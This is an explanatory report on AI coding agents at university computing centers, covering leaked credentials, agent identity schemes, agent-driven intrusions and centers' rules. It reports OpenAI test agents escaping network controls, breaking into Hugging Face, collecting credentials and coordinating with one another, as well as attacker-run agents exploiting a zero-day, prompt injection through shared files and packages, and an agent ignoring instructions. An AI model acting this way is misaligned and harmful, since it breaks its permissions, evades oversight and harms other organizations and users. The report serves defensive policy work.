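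### Keeping secrets and data away from the agent

Users can keep secrets out of the files an agent reads. NCAR tells them not to run an agent in a directory that contains private keys, tokens or restricted data. CARC's version of the harness blocks access to private SSH keys and prompts the user before it reads other credential files. But CARC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of the software, so reliably enforcing these limits also requires controls on the network and on credentials.

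Programs still need some secrets to work. NCAR and Aalto suggest storing them in environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) or in a dedicated secrets store, which keeps them out of commands and code. But Zheng and colleagues list printed environment variables among the places where secrets leak, and an agent may print them while debugging an error.

Universities can also provide accounts under their own contracts with model providers. MIT's agreement for Parley prohibits outside companies from training on the university's data. Harvard does not allow personal accounts or API keys for work on its cluster, and FASRC asks users to obtain keys for university-supported models under Harvard's agreement.

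A user can bypass such an arrangement by accident. The Kempner Institute warns that if a model key is already set on the account, perhaps from an earlier project, Claude Code may use it instead of the Harvard login. Claude Code could then send the biologist's data under the terms of a personal account without her realizing it. Even when the setup is correct, the contract governs only what the provider may do with the data, so the agent could still send the wrong file.

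If the model runs on the cluster, requests to it do not have to leave the center. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* shows users how to connect Claude Code to an openly available model on a compute node. The sample settings also deny access to common locations for keys and list no approved internet addresses for the harness's sandbox.

Running a local model can waste computing resources and produce worse answers. Ohio's example reserves a GPU and 16 processor cores for an hour, and they may sit idle while the researcher reads the agent's answer. The example model has eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small and much less capable than the best commercial models. Users can choose a larger one if they can get enough GPUs. A local model would not prevent the other leaks, since an agent can put a token in a visible command wherever its model runs.

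Another possibility is software that automatically removes secrets before they reach a log or a model. Zheng and colleagues question whether it could reliably do this everywhere a secret might appear. A cautious filter might break legitimate work by removing text that a program needs, such as a long random-looking identifier, while a looser one would let some secrets through. They also suggest rejecting commands that contain credentials, but a script could have the same effect without showing the secret in the command. They present both ideas as open problems and have not tested either.

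### Separate identities for agents

All these measures leave the agent working under its user's identity. NIST argues that agents should instead have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person responsible for them. An agent could then have less access than its user, and the records would show whether the agent or the user had acted.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project on using existing standards to identify and authorize software and AI agents. They asked for comments between February and April, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's applied cybersecurity center (NCCoE), NIST has released a summary of the comments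 and is still collecting feedback, but has not yet written the draft project description. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the center's current term for AI.

The project concentrates on businesses and government agencies. Its suggested uses include managing calendars, analyzing security information and releasing software, but not running research jobs. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This question is especially difficult for research, where an agent looking for the cause of a failed simulation may not know which files matter until it has read several of them.

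Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed a more detailed design in November 2026. A separate program would hold the agent's keys in secure hardware and never show them to the model. The user would approve a signed statement listing the services the agent may use, the actions it may take there and when its permission ends. The program would check each request against that statement before signing it. For each risky action, it would send a description to the user's phone for approval, which would cover only that action.

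This design would partly solve the problem of secrets in commands and logs, because the agent would have no long-lived token to put there. Each key would work for only one service, and the user could cancel it without changing her own login. The design works with SSH, so a cluster could in principle use it. However, NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without reading, so the system would have to request approval only for rare and serious actions.

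Ganesan has not yet built a full version. The design assumes that an attacker does not have administrator rights on the user's computer, but intruders on clusters have often gained root access. The design's largest limitation for research data is that it controls access to services, not to local files. Once the agent has logged in to the cluster under the biologist's account, it can open her files without another key, and it could still send their contents to a model provider she has approved.

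## Could an agent's access spread to other accounts and other sites?

The intruders of 2004 and 2020 mostly worked in four steps. They logged in to an ordinary account, gained root on a shared machine, collected other people's passwords and keys, and used those to enter the next site. In 2026 agents carried out all four steps against a company. Agents make the most difference at the second step, because they can find software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Agents have not made passwords noticeably easier to guess, but a hijacked agent doesn't need to guess one, because its user has already logged in.

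### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share machine-learning models and datasets. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into its servers without being told to. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then searched other companies' systems for answers to their test tasks.

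Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked on a task.

On July 10 the agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. A day later they were running commands on the company's servers. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers and were collecting more credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models or datasets.

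The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to the company's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most attacks in NCSA's records, which predate such agents, took one to three days. The Hugging Face intrusion was no shorter than a typical human one, but it covered far more machines than most.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from July 9 to July 13. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That averages 5.3 actions per minute for all the agents together. A single agent doing ordinary research at Harvard issued a median of 3.53 commands per minute during a session. The comparison is rough, because an action may not correspond to one command and Hugging Face could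 count only the actions it recovered. Still, a center that checked only for unusual speed could easily miss an intrusion like this among its users' own agents.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day.

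OpenAI took longer to notice what its own agents were doing. One of its teams had seen some agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI began investigating on July 19, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, because of an alert about unusual credential use. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

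### The campaign against East Asian universities

In September 2026 an attacker gave a group of agents the addresses of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning command-line access to the servers. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program that tests an organization's defenses by attacking them. Amazon's security researchers published their findings in November. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the agents chose their own steps and changed their approach as they learned.

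Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, describes a campaign that lasted about 48 hours and mostly failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without getting in. They also spent more than six hours trying more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on a university GPU server, the target that most resembled a research cluster, and failed there too.

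The agents broke into a server running MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labeling medical images, by finding a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix existed. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began to map the application. They later gained root access, according to Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026). The human attacker then directed them into a second university's network, where Amazon inferred that the attacker had used the same flaw to take over a server.

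Amazon discovered the campaign on September 10, when its researchers came across the attacker's Cairn server, which had mistakenly been left open to the internet without a login. They could read the prompts and the agents' output. Amazon worked with a government partner to notify the organizations. Greig does not report that either university had noticed the intrusion.

Amazon linked the attacker to China with moderate confidence, based on the targets, the language of the prompts and the server's time zone. On November 23, more than ten weeks after the agents found the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

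### What a hijacked agent already has

The failed attempts on the GPU server suggest that agents have changed little about the first step, guessing a login. A simple script could have tried the same 30,000 combinations, and requiring a second login factor would have stopped the script or the agent even after a correct guess.

An attacker can skip this step by hijacking an agent, which means planting instructions in something the agent reads and then follows. Li and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can use its user's SSH keys and submit jobs in her name, and that login checks and file permissions allow this even when they work as intended.

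An agent can read every project its user belongs to, not only the one it is working on. An attacker who hijacks it can therefore take data from several projects without the separate break-ins this might otherwise require.

Li and colleagues describe how an attacker's instructions could reach an agent on a cluster through a file in a project's shared directory, temporary storage that jobs on the same node share, or the output of a tool that someone has tampered with. The shared directory matters most for spread between accounts, because one file there can influence the agents of everyone who works on the project. Several hijacked agents could also pass data among themselves so that none of them looks suspicious on its own.

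OpenAI's agents showed that this kind of influence is realistic, although no outsider was directing them. Many were supposed to work separately but began leaving one another messages in a shared software service. They divided up the work and adopted one another's goals, and OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Agents on a research cluster also share storage, and they too may be unable to tell reliably who wrote a file or why.

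Li and colleagues carried out the attacks themselves to test a monitoring system they had built. Their paper shows that a hijacking can work on a cluster's hardware and software, but it does not show whether anyone has hijacked a real researcher's agent or how often an attempt would succeed.

### What Harvard's agents brought in

An attacker outside the cluster could reach an agent through material the agent downloads. Zheng and colleagues report that on Harvard's login nodes, 77.2 percent of agent users had an agent that fetched something from outside, and 13.1 percent had agents that did so more than a hundred times.

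| What agents did | Share of agent users |
|---|---|
| Copied code or installed packages from outside | 58.1% |
| Fetched other material from the web | 37.5% |
| Ran a web search | 15.6% |
| Ran extensions of any kind | 16.3% |

Research on prompt injection has mostly dealt with web browsing and search, but nearly four times as many users had agents that fetched code or packages as had agents that browsed or searched the web. Code and packages usually come with instructions that the agent is supposed to read, such as how to install a program. A malicious instruction among them would be hard to tell from a legitimate one.

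A person who installs a package also runs some risk, because the code itself may be harmful. An agent adds to this risk because it may follow instructions in the accompanying text. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often people fetched outside code, so their results do not show how much more exposed agent users are than everyone else.

Extensions, which give an agent new tools or standing instructions, run with all of the user's permissions, including access to her group's shared directories and computing time. Zheng and colleagues warn that a malicious extension could corrupt software that other people depend on. The damage would then reach colleagues who had never installed the extension and might not use agents at all.

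These figures measure exposure to outside material. Zheng and colleagues recorded that agents fetched it, but not whether any of it contained hostile instructions, and they report no confirmed prompt injection. Most of the material was probably harmless, but attackers do use software packages to reach victims. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links one group to several recent compromises of popular packages, and adds that attackers are beginning to probe AI systems that work with code. A researcher's agent could install a compromised package just as a researcher could.

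### From an ordinary account to root

File permissions still separate a hijacked agent from the accounts of people who share nothing with its user, but an agent with root access could bypass them. The University of Manchester (2026) runs part of the worldwide computing grid for particle physics, which accepts jobs from users at many other sites. It worries about stolen credentials because a job there can do anything a logged-in user can, and it therefore regards flaws that turn an ordinary account into root as critical. Jobs also run under one account per experiment, so staff cannot directly tell who sent them.

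At Stanford in 2004, security updates kept the intruder from gaining root on some machines. Updates offer less protection against an agent that finds new flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the universities found new flaws in particular applications, but an intruder with an ordinary cluster account would more often need a flaw in Linux itself to gain root.

In 2026, a researcher found Copy Fail with the help of AI. This flaw let an ordinary user gain root on most versions of Linux released since 2017. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori, with help from a team that used AI-assisted analysis, but does not specify how much the AI contributed.

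According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), the Linux security team received a report of Lee's discovery on March 23, and a fix entered the Linux source code on April 1. The flaw became public on April 29, and within 24 hours anyone could download a working program that exploited it.

Four weeks after its release, the fix had evidently not reached every version of Linux that clusters use. On April 29 Harvard's computing center told users that no fix was available and shut down all the login nodes, according to FAS Research Computing's *Login and OOD node access restricted due to serious security issue* (2026). The closure lasted about 16 hours. Jobs kept running on the compute nodes, so an agent running inside a job could have continued working while its user was locked out.

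Other centers also acted within a day or so. University of Michigan's *“Copy Fail” Linux Privilege Escalation* (2026) lists the university's research clusters among the systems at critical risk and describes emergency work through the night. At the University of Wisconsin, CHTC (2026) shut down its systems on the morning of April 30 as a precaution and expected them to stay offline through at least the next day. The University of Tartu's center in Estonia, UTHPC (2026), closed its incident after about seven hours. Georgia Tech (2026) paused running jobs during an emergency shutdown and had its Phoenix cluster back online on May 1. It acknowledged that the timing was difficult for students finishing their coursework.

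More flaws of the same kind followed. Berkeley Lab's *Dirty Frag CVE-2026-43284* (2026) reports that programs exploiting one of them, Dirty Frag, became public on May 7, before official fixes were available. Hamburg University of Technology closed its cluster over what it counted as the third such flaw in three weeks, according to its computer center's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026), dated May 11. The center announced the reopening on May 18.

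Another flaw later forced Hamburg to shut down many of its CPU nodes and all of its GPU nodes. Fixes were ready for testing on July 8, but the center also had to install an overdue update to its shared filesystem. A day later it reported a further flaw (TUHH computer center's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026)). Tartu also dealt with another Linux flaw that month and had restored the affected services by midnight on July 23, according to UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident*.

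The notices from Berkeley Lab, Hamburg and Tartu do not connect these later flaws to AI, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole series to it. Copy Fail shows that defenders can benefit from AI too, since Linux developers had a fix before the public knew of the flaw. But centers have to install each fix on machines that are running other people's work. UW–Madison's *Copy Fail Vulnerability (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) recommended installing available fixes within three days, but an attacker could download a working exploit within one day.

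### Other people's keys and the next site

An intruder who has root on a login node gains little from using an agent to collect other users' credentials, because the operators of Kobalos automated that step years ago. Working out what each stolen credential gives access to and where to go next has been slower, and the TeraGrid intruder did much of it by hand.

Working without a person, agents at Hugging Face gathered credentials for databases, code storage, internal messaging and cloud services from machines in four regions on July 12 alone. They had also crossed from one organization to another without being instructed to. Before they reached Hugging Face, they had taken control of part of a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, while looking for answers there.

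That same month, an operator used agents in an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. Starting from a single portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems and compromised 85 accounts between July 1 and July 4, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. Tenable sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in such threats.

People may have done much of that work. Dream, the Israeli security company that disclosed the attack, said the system needed little human steering. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but called it a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*.

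On a research cluster, a hijacked agent might reach another site without root or anyone else's credentials. If the biologist keeps an SSH key without a passphrase for a second university's cluster, her agent can use it to log in there, as the intruders of 2020 did with such keys, and would have all of her rights. Keys that expire after a day leave less time for this, though a fast agent may not need a whole day.

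The same agent could reach strangers' files only if it had root access or if the owners, or their own agents, had left the permissions too open.

### Do these incidents apply to a research cluster?

Lentner points out that quotas and file permissions limit an agent just as they limit its user, so installing an agent does not by itself give it access to the whole cluster. These limits do not stop someone who hijacks the agent from using the user's rights. File permissions also no longer protect other users if a flaw gives the agent root access.

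Human intruders did all this without agents in the 2004 break-ins. The same basic precautions therefore still help, such as prompt updates, short-lived keys and a second login factor. The agents that attacked the universities failed at two of the three targets whose outcomes Constantin describes.

An intruder working by hand can pursue only so many leads and has to sleep. Greig quotes CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief for the investigation, as saying that the agents ran for 16 hours without a break. Moses also warned that an agent that exploits a new flaw within minutes can finish before many security teams have looked at the first alert. This would be especially difficult for university computing centers if nobody is watching at night. More people could also become attackers, because someone who can state a goal in plain language may no longer need the skill or patience to carry it out.

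These incidents involved an unreleased model or an attacker's tools. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for OpenAI's internal use, and the company was testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards. That is very different from a researcher asking Claude Code to fix a job script. The incident does not show how often a released agent would attack another system on its own, and the Harvard study does not report any that did.

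The difference is less reassuring when an attacker runs the agent, because the attacker chooses the model and its safeguards. Cairn is open-source, and Greig reports that Google has seen attackers use it against US aerospace companies. Another tool, Artex, can work with any language model, according to an FBI warning. In August 2026, OpenAI expected that many other models, including open ones, would soon match what its agents had done. If so, an attacker with a stolen research account would not need access to an unreleased model.

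## What rules have computing centers set for agents?

Computing centers disagree about how much an agent may do on a cluster, but most of those with published rules make the account holder responsible for everything the agent does. Purdue RCAC tells users they are accountable for an agent's actions "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". In a draft guide, CHTC at the University of Wisconsin warns that "the agent did it" is no excuse for deleted data or an overloaded scheduler. LUMI and Aalto University point out that nobody can hold an agent accountable. At Harvard, FASRC also makes users responsible for what their agents spend on outside models and for reviewing any extensions before an agent uses them.

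### Is it fair to blame the user?

The user decides to start the agent, chooses its permissions and is usually the only person who knows what it is supposed to do. The rule that users are responsible for their agents' actions is also easy to apply, because staff do not have to work out whether a person or an agent issued a command. If centers accepted "the agent did it" as a defense, anyone caught mining cryptocurrency could use it.

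The rule is harder to defend when an agent acts faster than its user can follow, as RCAC acknowledges agents can, and harder still when someone has hijacked the agent. A biologist whose agent obeyed instructions hidden in a downloaded package is more like the victim of a stolen password than like a careless user. None of the centers' rules treats her case separately. The University of Arizona comes closest. After stopping an agent, its staff try to contact the user to find out what caused the problem, and it restricts access only for repeated or significant violations.

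Responsibility can influence the choices a user makes before the agent starts, such as which directory it works in, whether it must ask before deleting files and whether it runs overnight. It influences individual commands much less. Agents at Harvard issued a median of one command every 17 seconds during a session. A person could read most of those commands for a few minutes, but not for a whole working day.

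FASRC tells users to monitor their agent sessions actively, yet the median agent process on its cluster had been running for 7.5 days, longer than anyone would watch a program. Some of those agents may have been idle for much of that time, and FASRC may have written its rule after the measurements, but what users did was still far from what the rule requires.

Holding the user responsible also does not help the people who suffer the damage. If an agent deletes another user's only copy of a dataset, suspending the agent's owner does not restore it. Most of the other rules are therefore meant to prevent damage.

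### How the published rules differ

In May 2026, administrators were still looking for ways to handle the risks of agents. Clapham (2026), who works at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics center in England, asked how others were handling them. The message, *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, went to the Beowulf mailing list, where people who build and run clusters exchange advice.

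Sayed (2026) replied that agents could "run amok" on less important data, because they could not reach the backup copy of all critical and clinical data. Dag (2026) found agents surprisingly useful for supporting clusters, but had them write scripts for any substantial change, then reviewed and ran the scripts by hand. Dag was "kinda terrified" of what less careful users might do. The next day, Clapham described the community as split among giving agents completely separate access, refusing them, and "advancing with hope as a strategy".

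Computing centers' published rules for agents differ widely. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* has the strictest general rule, which prohibits agents from working through a task on their own. Two other institutions set limits to protect data. The University of Utah's *Coding Agents* keeps outside AI tools away from systems that hold sensitive data, and Fred Hutch, a cancer research center in Seattle, bars any AI tool on its cluster that sends data to outside servers.

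Other centers mainly address where agents run. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users of the Palmetto cluster to start an agent inside a job. *AI Guidance* from ALCF, the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, only recommends this.

Utah last updated its rules on May 6, 2026, and the University of Southern California (USC) on July 16. The other pages in the table are undated, so it is usually impossible to tell which center acted first.

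| Center | What it allows | Where agents may run | When the user must approve | What staff or software may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Supervised agents; no autonomous workflows | Heavy work on compute nodes only | Every action | Autonomous or poorly supervised agents and their jobs, immediately |
| University of Utah (May 6, 2026) | Approved agents only; no autonomous agents | Outside the systems for sensitive data | Every command | Not stated |
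| Fred Hutch | Models that run offline; no tools that contact outside AI services | Within the center's own systems | People submit and manage the jobs | Not stated |
| NCAR | Assistants that ask before running commands | Light use on login nodes | Every shell command | Not stated |
| CARC at USC (July 16, 2026) | Claude Code and Codex with the center's settings | Login and compute nodes; heavy work in jobs | Job submissions and some other actions | Software blocks prohibited actions |
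| NERSC | Assistants directed by the user | Login nodes for small programs | Recommended for changes | Not stated |
| Purdue RCAC | Agents in general | Login nodes for light use; real work in jobs | Destructive or irreversible actions | Disruptive agents, without notice |
| Clemson University | Coding assistants | Compute nodes only | Users should review each action they approve | Not stated |
| MIT CSAIL | Any agent | Laptops, workstations and compute nodes, but not Slurm login nodes | Not required | A script kills agents on Slurm login nodes |
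| FASRC at Harvard | Agents that the user monitors | Limited numbers on login nodes; in a sandbox where possible | Not required | Automatic limits possible if agents become disruptive |
| LUMI | Agents that the user monitors, preferably one at a time | In a container | Not required, but preferred after reading outside material | Disruptive agents; any agent if a login node becomes unstable |
| ALCF | Agents, without help from support staff | Compute nodes recommended | Not stated | New processes above a fixed limit on login nodes |

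A center can check where an agent runs more easily than whether its user approved a command. CSAIL, for instance, lets users choose their agents but keeps agents off the login nodes, which everyone needs for submitting jobs. Such rules protect the login nodes, but an agent on a compute node can still delete shared files or submit thousands of jobs. Different rules can apply on the same cluster. FASRC tells users to limit the number of agents they run on login nodes, while the Kempner Institute tells its own researchers not to run any there.

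Some large centers appear to have no published rules specifically for agents, among them the Texas Advanced Computing Center and OLCF, the main supercomputing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As of January 2026, OLCF's general policy held users accountable for their actions, reserved each account for one named person, and allowed OLCF to disable an account that more than one person used. It is unclear whether letting an agent use an account counts as sharing it under this policy, because an agent is not a person.

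Centers have also borrowed from each other. LUMI adapted its guide from Aalto's, and Aalto and Harvard warn in the same words that if agents become disruptive, "we may introduce automations to moderate their activities." Similar rules at several centers are therefore not independent evidence that the rules work.

### Arizona's ban on autonomous workflows

The University of Arizona prohibits autonomous workflows, which it defines as those in which an agent repeatedly acts without approval for each action until it reaches a goal or condition set by the user. Its examples include an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and tries again, and one that resubmits jobs based on earlier results. The university also prohibits agents from starting other agents on their own. Agents may run commands that the user has reviewed and approved. Researchers may also train models, run chatbots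 and have an assistant edit code under their supervision.

The university argues that agents may behave unpredictably, get around safeguards and leave staff unable to work out what happened. Ordinary scripts can also cause trouble, and Arizona's AI-only ban would not have covered the user in France whose script submitted about 34,000 jobs a day. But after an accident, staff can read a script and expect it to do much the same thing again, whereas an agent may choose different commands the next time, and the cluster keeps little record of why it chose the earlier ones.

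Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem for the science. Someone checking an agent's work later may be unable to tell which run produced the published result and which runs were abandoned. A researcher may accept that uncertainty to get results faster. The best reason for a ban is that other users of the cluster share the risk without getting faster results themselves.

Arizona does not count instructions in a prompt as human oversight. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed and ran machine-learning experiments on a shared cluster. Early in the project, it trained a model on a login node despite written instructions not to. The researchers then added a script that rejected training commands outside a job, and they report no further violations. One violation isn't enough to estimate how often agents ignore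 instructions, but it supports Arizona's refusal to rely on instructions alone. The script is also an alternative to a ban, since it fixed the problem without requiring a person to approve every command.

A ban can rule out research that puts little strain on a cluster. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) ran up to 12 Claude Code agents at once on a university cluster to examine how much empirical results depend on the analyst. Each agent had six processor cores and 40 GB of memory in its own container, a sandbox that packages a program with the files it needs. It could read the shared data but not change them, and it had a private workspace so that the agents could not influence one another. Together, the agents used at most 72 cores, a modest number for a large cluster. At Arizona, a person would have had to approve each action, even though the containers already limited the damage the agents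 could do.

The ban may also affect agent training. Arizona encourages ordinary model training, but its rules for agents apply once a model can run commands on the cluster. A laboratory that trained a coding agent by letting it practice there would apparently need a person to approve each command. That would be impossible at the scale of ROME, whose developers used more than a million recorded attempts.

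Arizona allows staff to stop activity that looks autonomous before they know what the user intended. They may sometimes kill a legitimate job and delay a researcher's work. But if they waited for the user to answer an email, other researchers could lose their files, especially if the agent is running at night.

### Approving each command

Other centers try to keep the benefits of agents by having a person approve the agents' actions. NCAR tells users not to turn on a harness's automatic mode on shared systems. With approval required, a user can catch a runaway loop of job submissions, a large deletion or a job that would use a lot of computing time before it starts. The agent can still read the logs, find the error and propose a correction, which the user can usually judge in less time than it would take to work one out.

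The difficulty is the number of decisions. At the median Harvard rate, one agent issues about 212 commands an hour during a session:

3.53 × 60 ≈ 212

Twelve agents working at that rate would issue a command every 1.4 seconds. Not every command would need approval, because in Claude Code's manual mode the harness runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. At Harvard, four programs that just display all or part of a file accounted for about 63 percent of the file-reading and editing commands that agents ran. Even if only a third of all commands required approval, a user with one agent would face about 70 requests an hour.

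Frequent routine approval requests are likely to cause what NERSC calls approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention and "the safety signal becomes meaningless". A user who approves every request without reading it gives the agent as much freedom as automatic mode would, but the center may believe that someone is supervising the agent.

NERSC advises users to let agents do routine work inside a sandbox and have them ask permission only when they need to go beyond it. Its general guide recommends a mode that lets an agent change files in its working directory without asking. For Claude Code, however, NERSC recommends manual mode, in which the agent asks before it modifies anything. Manual mode gives users more chances to catch mistakes, but it also produces more of the approval requests that cause fatigue.

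Purdue asks for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* distinguishes research tasks, such as exploring a dataset or debugging a script, from operations, such as deleting data, canceling jobs and changing permissions. Mistakes in research tasks usually do little harm and are soon visible, so users can let the agent keep trying. Operations call for more care.

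Requiring approval only for dangerous commands makes better use of a person's attention than requiring it for every command, but it misses damage that builds up from individually harmless steps, such as thousands of status checks or file searches. Users would also need limits on the number of such requests.

Approval also works only if the user understands the command. Dag, who supports clusters professionally, makes an agent check its proposals against technical documentation and estimates that this finds an error 90 percent of the time. A biologist who does not know the scheduler well might approve many of the same proposals because they look plausible. None of these centers has published data on how many harmful commands its users catch.

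### Open use with guidance

Lentner describes Purdue's position on agents as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". Lentner's working hypothesis is that agents are mostly harmless if the center gives them the right information. Purdue therefore puts a file on each cluster that describes the cluster's storage, software and job rules, including the ban on heavy work on login nodes. Purdue wants every agent to read this file before running a command.

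Purdue's computing center, RCAC, once published permission settings for five harnesses and described them as enforced on its clusters. RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that the center withdrew them after review and testing because users install their own harnesses, which a system-wide file does not reliably control. Users now set the permissions themselves. RCAC's acceptable-use page still mentions the published settings, so someone who reads only that page might count on protection that no longer exists.

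This experience is a good argument for open use. A rule that the center cannot enforce mainly restrains users who would have been careful anyway, and it may give others a false sense of safety. Open use also makes it easier for users to admit that something has gone wrong, since a researcher who had broken a ban would have a reason to keep quiet. Lentner wants researchers to report bad advice from agents so that staff can see how they fail. Aalto asks users to tell staff which agent they use and how, and offers to go through the logs with them if they suspect a problem.

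Centers that allow open use can still stop an agent. RCAC can stop a disruptive one without notice, as it can any other program, and Aalto's administrators will kill agents that threaten the system's stability. But staff generally step in after the trouble has begun, which is too late if the agent has already deleted something. An agent can also ignore the instructions in the file that Purdue supplies, just as the agent in the machine-learning experiments ignored its instructions.

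Some of the more permissive centers treat their rules as provisional. LUMI may impose stricter rules if needed to keep the system stable. Aalto invites researchers to work out good practices with its staff, but notes that the university has no officially approved way to use agents on its systems. A researcher there can use an agent without breaking the cluster's rules, but cannot cite university approval if the agent leaks data.

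### Keeping agents on separate systems

A mistake with sensitive data may be impossible to reverse, so some centers keep agents away from such data. Utah lets users run Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode in its general environment, but allows no outside AI tools in its protected environment. Utah also prohibits more autonomous agents such as OpenClaw on all its systems.

Utah hosts an open model, so researchers would not have to send data to a company. As of May 2026 they could not use it with protected data either, because its server was in the general environment. The center was waiting for hardware to offer the service in both the general and protected environments. Strict separation can therefore require a center to buy some equipment twice, and researchers with the most sensitive data get the least help until the second set is installed.

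Fred Hutch bars researchers from connecting to a commercial model from anywhere on its shared cluster, even with test data, unless they have a formally approved exception. They may run offline models, and they may use code that an AI tool wrote elsewhere once they have reviewed every line and removed any connection to the tool. Fred Hutch also wants AI tools to write workflows rather than submit or manage jobs. A person then reviews the workflow before it uses shared resources, and the researchers have a file they can publish and run again.

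Separating agents from sensitive data does not depend on users paying attention or agents following instructions, so it avoids the main weaknesses of user approval and written guidance. It is less useful against overload, because an agent in Utah's general environment can still flood the scheduler there. It also fails if someone copies sensitive files into the general environment.

Separate systems protect against different risks. The backup that Sayed described would let an organization recover deleted data, but would not by itself stop an agent from sending the working copy to a model provider. Aalto has set up a separate login server for coding tools, which should keep agents from slowing the login node that everyone else uses. In *Using AI Coding Agents*, UCSB offers researchers isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) for trying agents, but cautions that these reduce the possible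 damage without eliminating it.

### Can a ban last?

Zheng and colleagues argue that neither banning agents nor treating them as ordinary users will work for long. A ban would give up the benefits and be difficult to enforce, because agents use the same command line, files and scheduler as people. If centers apply the ordinary rules, the extra load and the unsafe shortcuts will grow as more researchers adopt agents. Zheng and colleagues want centers to recognize agents as a distinct kind of user, with interfaces and policies designed for how agents work. They also want agents to take account of local rules and of how their requests affect other users.

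Arizona could answer that a rule is worth having even if it is hard to enforce. Centers often cannot detect cryptocurrency mining, but prohibiting it lets them act as soon as they find a case. Arizona could also use the tracing method from the Harvard study to find many of the agents running on its login nodes, though not those running on laptops.

A ban on autonomous workflows also gives up only part of the benefit of using agents. A researcher at Arizona can develop code with an agent on a laptop, test it on a small sample and submit the real job by hand. This would be enough for many ordinary programming tasks, though it is slower than letting the agent handle the whole cycle and impractical when the data are too large or too sensitive to copy.

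Arizona could add that the Harvard proposal is not yet ready for a center to install. Zheng and colleagues present their main ideas as open problems, and they observed agents weakening safeguards, which is among the best evidence for caution. Arizona could also argue that a ban is safer until better controls exist, because a center can lift it at any time but users may never recover a deleted dataset.

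That is a reasonable argument for a temporary ban, but a weaker one for a permanent ban. About a fifth of the users in the Harvard study ran agents. If Arizona's researchers are similar, many of them would have to change how they work or hide their use of agents. The ban also applies to an agent in a well-designed container much as it does to one that can access everything in a user's account, so researchers have little reason to build the container.

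No center appears to have published how many users follow its rules, how often staff stop an agent, or whether accidents became rarer after a rule took effect. Zheng and colleagues counted risky commands at Harvard, but most of those were not necessarily violations, and a study of one cluster cannot show what would have happened under Arizona's rules. If Arizona published how many workflows it has terminated and the reason for each, that would help other centers judge whether a ban prevents accidents or mostly interrupts harmless work.

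## Which technical safeguards can a center enforce, and how well do they work?

Written policies work only if users and their agents follow them, but a center can back them up with software. A file of local advice that agents read is the easiest safeguard to provide, but also the weakest. Stronger safeguards include network barriers that an ordinary account cannot cross.

### Files that tell agents the local rules

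Language models have a good deal of general information about clusters but little about any particular one. Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* warns that they may write job scripts for a scheduler the center does not run or use paths on the wrong filesystem. NERSC also lists invented scheduler options and confusion between login and compute nodes, and calls such mistakes "common failure modes, not rare edge cases."

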